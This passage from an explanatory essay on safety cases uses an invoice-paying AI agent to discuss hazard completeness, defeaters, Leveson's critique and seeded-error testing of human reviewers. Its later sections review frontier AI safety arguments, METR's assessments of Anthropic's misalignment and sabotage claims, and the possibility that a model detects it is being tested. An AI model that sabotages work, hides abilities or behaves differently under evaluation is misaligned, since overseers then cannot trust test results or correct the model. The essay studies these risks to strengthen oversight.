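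The claim that no unlisted failure will occur has the weakest support. A tester can submit 50 duplicate invoices to see how the agent handles them, but cannot test for a hazard that nobody has thought of. A year without an unexpected failure is also poor evidence against one that happens once every five years. The company's list omits the hazard that the agent could email one supplier's bank details to another, and one such email would disprove the claim.

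Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of each of the three hazard claims and 70% sure that the list is complete, and treats the four judgements as independent. The assessor should then be about 60% sure of the whole case:

> 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 0.60

Better tests that made the assessor 99% sure of each hazard claim would raise overall confidence to only 68%. Raising confidence that the list is complete from 70% to 90% would bring it to 77%. Companies will probably be tempted to focus on the tests anyway, because they know how to run them.

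The list of hazards for Hawkins's pump has the same weakness. The developers note that it may be incomplete, and then learn from a report that some patients had allergic reactions to the materials in earlier pumps, a hazard the list had left out. Hawkins recommends that the developers add the hazard, argue that their process for making the list was sound, and give users a way to report others. Reporting can catch hazards that the process missed, though usually only after they have appeared. The invoice company could ask suppliers, as well as the reviewer, to report odd behaviour by the agent.

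### Removing doubts one at a time

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim in a safety case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three kinds, which differ in what they challenge. Each could apply to the claim that the invoice reviewer stops nearly all wrong payments.

| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
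| Rebutting | The claim itself | Last week five wrong payments a day reached the bank |
| Undermining | The evidence | The reviewer knew which day the test would take place |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The test used only misread digits, so it cannot show that the reviewer catches forged invoices |

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, developed eliminative argumentation, a method in which confidence in a claim grows as people identify reasons to doubt it, called defeaters, and remove them. A thousand correct payments add little confidence that the reviewer catches errors, because they would look the same if the reviewer never read an invoice. Showing that the reviewer did not know the date of the test adds more, because it removes a reason to doubt a good result.

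Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as the number of doubts removed out of the number identified. If the company has thought of six and removed four, it writes 4|6. The score is not a probability, and the two remaining doubts may be trivial or fatal. If somebody thinks of a seventh, the score falls to 4|7 although the oversight hasn't changed, which may discourage people from looking for more doubts. A company could also add ten silly doubts, dismiss them all and report 14|16. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters of this kind. It recommends recording why each defeater matters, how severe it is and the reasons for any later dismissal, so that a reviewer can check them.

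Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby take a related approach in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want each step of the argument to be deductive, so that if the lower claims are true, the claim above them must be true. The invoice company must therefore state the completeness claim, because the three hazard claims do not imply the top claim without it. Bloomfield and Rushby add a systematic search for defeaters, along with "countercases", which are arguments for the opposite conclusion.

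Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, asks for an argument so thorough that no new information about hazards to the system or defeaters to the argument could change the assessment. This is a useful target, but an assessor cannot confirm that anyone has reached it. The invoice company might have thought its original case was this thorough until the forged invoice arrived.

In practice some doubts always remain. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to AI, treats a safety case as incomplete until its developers have refuted each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

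A disqualifying condition is in effect a rebutting defeater that the drafter has written in advance and that the company may not accept as a residual doubt. For example, the company may accept some uncertainty about whether its reviewer is good at spotting forgeries, but it may not accept that the agent can alter all of the reviewer's records. Doubts that are not disqualifying conditions fall under the general duty, where the company can weigh them against the rest of the evidence. A drafter can therefore test a proposed condition by asking whether any sensible assessor would ever accept it as a residual doubt. If one might, the condition belongs under the general duty or in a presumption that the company can rebut.

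### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, whose hazard analysis method the invoice company used, is a prominent critic of safety cases. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. Her main concern is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one has already reached and to overlook the rest. Someone whose job is to argue that the invoice agent is safe will collect reasons why it is. She wants analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe.

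Both sides cite the loss of a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the aircraft's safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool" and found that it had missed the key dangers, according to Hawkins. But Haddon-Cave also concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss.

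Leveson (2014) raised other objections to safety cases in a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, prompted by the newspaper article *The Next Accident Awaits*. Some American companies, Leveson wrote, were promoting safety cases to escape rigorous procedures that their industries already had to follow. Leveson added that regulators able to judge a complicated argument were hard to find, and that the US government was unlikely to pay for enough of them. Leveson also pointed out that SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, had one of the best records anywhere without using safety cases.

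Les Chambers, an engineer who had written a safety case for an underground railway, objected in the same discussion that every kind of regulation is open to confirmation bias, because developers always present evidence to the regulator and can be selective. Chambers added that a perfect record of a review or test may reveal little about how well the work was done. Leveson answered that the bias does not arise when a regulator requires a company to follow a specific process, because the company doesn't choose what to tell the regulator. Another message to the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, argued that an assessor reads much the same documents with or without a safety case, so any bias should affect both kinds of assessment equally.

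Leveson's answer seems too strong, because analysts still choose what to include in the control structure even though hazard analysis is a prescribed process. But this shows only that hazard analysis, the alternative to safety cases, is also open to bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that producing a safety case free of such bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible.

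Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who are proponents of safety cases, reject the criticism that engineers only ever write them at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Hawkins's method is meant to reduce this bias by requiring developers to challenge their own argument each time they divide a claim, before an independent reviewer sees it. Developers keep the challenges on file after answering them so readers can see what they considered. A developer who wants the system to pass may still choose challenges that are easy to answer.

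A list of disqualifying conditions partly meets Leveson's objection, because the assessor has to look for specific faults. But the bias remains if the assessor would prefer not to find any. The invoice company could give an internal auditor a week to try to get a payment out unchecked, and credit for succeeding. If the auditor tries hard and fails, the company has better evidence than it would get from a finance director who tried once and was relieved when nothing happened.

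No study seems to have settled whether safety cases make systems safer than the alternatives do. In the mailing-list discussion, Leveson warned against comparing countries' accident rates, which depend on wealth, technology and culture as well as on regulation. The same caution applies to SUBSAFE, whose record could have many causes other than the absence of safety cases.

### What a test with known errors can prove

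The reviewer's catch rate is the only part of the company's case that depends heavily on statistics. The company can measure it by mixing seeded errors, which are wrong payments it has prepared itself, in with the agent's real payments and counting how many of the seeded errors the reviewer stops. Suppose the requirement sets a minimum catch rate of 80%, slightly above the 75% the company needs if it tolerates one wrong payment a day.

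If a reviewer catches each error with probability *c*, and the errors are independent and equally hard, the chance of catching all of *n* errors is

> *c* × *c* × ... × *c* = *cⁿ*.

A reviewer whose true catch rate is 80% has a 5.5% chance of catching 13 out of 13 errors and a 4.4% chance of catching 14 out of 14. So if the reviewer catches all 14, the company can rule out a catch rate below 80% at 95% confidence, meaning that a reviewer below 80% would get this result less than 5% of the time. Testing for a higher minimum rate requires many more errors.

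| Catch rate to prove, at 95% confidence | Seeded errors needed if the reviewer misses none | Working weeks, at one seeded error a day |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 11 | 3 |
| 80% | 14 | 3 |
| 90% | 29 | 6 |
| 95% | 59 | 12 |
| 99% | 299 | 60 |

A test that allows no misses often fails good reviewers. Someone who catches 90% of errors, well above the minimum, has only a 23% chance of catching 14 in a row. The company can allow one miss if it tests with 22 errors, but the same reviewer still passes only 34% of the time. Proving that a reviewer is above the minimum takes a long test unless the reviewer is far above it.

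Repeating a short test until the reviewer passes doesn't solve the problem. A reviewer with a true rate of 79% has a 3.7% chance of passing the 14-error test on a single attempt, but a 31% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The company should decide in advance how many errors to use and report every test it runs.

A bad result can be conclusive more quickly. Suppose the reviewer catches 11 of 20. If the true rate were 80%, a result this low would occur only about 1% of the time, and even less often if the true rate were higher. An assessor can reasonably conclude that the reviewer falls short of 80%.

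Suppose instead that the reviewer catches 16 of 20, or 80%. Neither the company nor an objector has proved its case. A reviewer with a true rate of only 60% would do at least this well about 5% of the time, and a reviewer who just meets the minimum would catch 16 on average. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%.

The verdict then depends on the burden of proof. The verdicts below are for a test with 20 errors, if both sides have to reach 95% confidence.

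| Errors caught, out of 20 | Company must prove the rate is at least 80% | Objector must prove the rate is below 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Pass | Pass |
| 13 to 19 | Fail | Pass |
| 12 or fewer | Fail | Fail |

A company that must prove its reviewer meets the required catch rate passes only with a perfect score, while one that only has to avoid being shown to fall below that rate passes with a score of 13. This is true whether the drafter wrote "the reviewer must catch at least 80%" or "oversight is unacceptable if the reviewer catches less than 80%".

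The invoice company's draft puts the burden of proof on the company if checks block fewer than three payments in 400, but doesn't specify who must prove that oversight is effective in other cases. The drafter could add that the company must prove it, and state the number of seeded errors and the level of confidence required.

An unclear result could also lead to more testing instead of an immediate verdict. With 200 seeded errors, only catch rates between roughly 75% and 85% would remain undecided, compared with 65% to 95% with 20. At one seeded error per working day, the larger test would take 40 weeks, so the company would need a deadline and a limit on payments in the meantime.

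### Whether the test resembles the work

The calculations assume that seeded errors are as hard to catch as real ones, which is difficult to arrange. If a tester changes one digit of an account number on the approval screen but leaves the agent's summary alone, the reviewer may notice that the two disagree. When the agent makes the mistake, the summary usually repeats it. The tester therefore has to introduce the error before the agent writes its summary. The payment system also has to block every seeded payment, even if the reviewer approves it, without showing the reviewer which payments are seeded.

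The mix of seeded errors also matters. Suppose that 16 of the 20 seeded errors are misread digits and four are forged invoices, and the reviewer catches every misread digit but no forgeries. The score is 16 out of 20, but if half of the real errors were forgeries, the reviewer would catch only 50% of them all. A company that wants to prove a rate of 80% for each of five kinds of error needs to seed at least 14 of each, or 70 in total. It could use examples from its own past mistakes, but somebody eventually noticed those, so they may be easier to catch than those nobody noticed.

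Seeding also makes errors more common. One seeded error a day raises the number of wrong payments from four to five, which probably matters little. Seeding all 20 in one day would raise the share of wrong payments from 1% to about 6%, and the mammogram study suggests that people miss fewer errors when errors are more common.

Reviewers may also behave differently if they know or suspect they are being tested. Airports have the same problem when they test screeners by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. The invoice company should tell its reviewer that it runs tests, because secret tests would damage trust once the reviewer found out. It should not say when the tests happen. Spreading the errors over several months makes it harder for the reviewer to stay unusually alert for the whole test.

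People who test AI models also face a version of this problem. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, examined an Anthropic report on the risk that a model would sabotage its users' work. METR raised the possibility that some test results were weaker evidence because the model could detect that it was being tested.

If a test with seeded errors is easier than the real work, or makes the reviewer more careful, the measured catch rate will be too high. A low score is then even stronger evidence of inadequate review, but a high score proves little, so seeded errors are usually better at showing that a disqualifying condition holds than that it does not. The exception is a test with errors much subtler than the agent ever makes, which an adequate reviewer could fail.

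The company can check the result against real errors. The agent makes about 20 in a five-day week, and a second employee could find most of them by fully checking all 2,000 payments after the reviewer has finished, which would take 100 hours at three minutes each. This avoids artificial errors, but the second employee will also miss some errors, probably the same difficult ones the reviewer missed, which makes the reviewer seem more accurate than they are. Doing this once or twice a year and using seeded errors in between seems a reasonable compromise.

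The results also become outdated. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, a large share of major accidents happen after a change in a system or in how people operate it. A score from last year's agent may not apply to this year's agent, even if the reviewer and the screen are the same.

### Safety cases for advanced AI

AI developers have begun to make similar arguments about their most capable models. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines an argument that a model can't give much help to cyberattackers. The argument depends on tests of the model's skills, and a potential defeater is that attackers could get more out of the model than the testers did. Putting a number on confidence in such an argument proved difficult, although trying to do so improved the argument. The paper also proposes an order for investigating defeaters,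 so that developers can deal with the most significant ones first.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers several hazards, including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Its argument about misalignment in high-stakes settings has eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and is unknown to Anthropic.

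The seventh claim is that "threat modeling is sufficient". It has much the same role as the completeness claim in the invoice company's case, because the rest of the argument covers only the threats that Anthropic considered. Anthropic spends about nine pages on covert abilities and about two on this claim. Page counts are a crude measure, but the difference fits the pattern in the smaller case, where developers can report many tests for a known hazard but have much less to say about unknown ones.

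These arguments are hard for outsiders to check. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that somebody could clearly verify or falsify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Cotra worries that people are discussing how to audit safety claims before there is enough science to audit them against.

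### An assessor who agreed but was not convinced

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low as of July. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods in use would detect a higher risk.

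A person can consistently accept a conclusion and find some of the evidence for it inadequate. Someone can think a house is probably not on fire and still consider the silence of a broken smoke alarm poor evidence of that. METR agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less weight to safeguards and to alignment training, the part of a model's training meant to give it the right aims.

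Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could examine the argument but not run their own tests of the safeguards. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions before publication. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An assessor who saw only the public report might have reached a more favourable view. A requirement should therefore specify what an assessor may see and whether the deployer can block the assessor's conclusions.

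In other reviews, METR has also separated the truth of a conclusion from the strength of the evidence for it. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. METR had much more access to internal data for its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

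A regulator who had to turn the October finding into a verdict would need to know exactly what the requirement asked.

| Wording of the requirement | Verdict on METR's October finding |
|---|---|
| The developer must show that the risk is probably low | Probably pass |
| The developer must confidently rule out dangerous misalignment | Fail |
| Deployment is unacceptable if somebody proves that the model is dangerously misaligned | Pass |
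| Deployment is unacceptable if assessors cannot be confident that the developer's methods would detect a higher risk | Fail |

The first two requirements are positive standards and the last two are disqualifying conditions, and each form gives one pass and one fail. The stricter standard fails the developer because it requires high confidence, and the stricter condition does so because it counts weak evidence as a fault in itself. Drafters who want a list but worry about hidden faults can also make weak evidence a disqualifying condition. At the invoice company, oversight could count as unacceptable if nobody has measured the reviewer's catch rate in the past six months. An assessor can check this from the test records without proving that the catch rate is low.

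METR's main reason for thinking the risk is low also matters for an oversight requirement. An invoice agent that could pay only £5 at a time would be low-risk even if its reviewer never looked at the screen. It would satisfy a rule that limited risk but not one that required effective oversight. The difference would matter if the company raised the limit to £50,000, because the case for safety depended on the old limit and the reviewer still wouldn't be looking.
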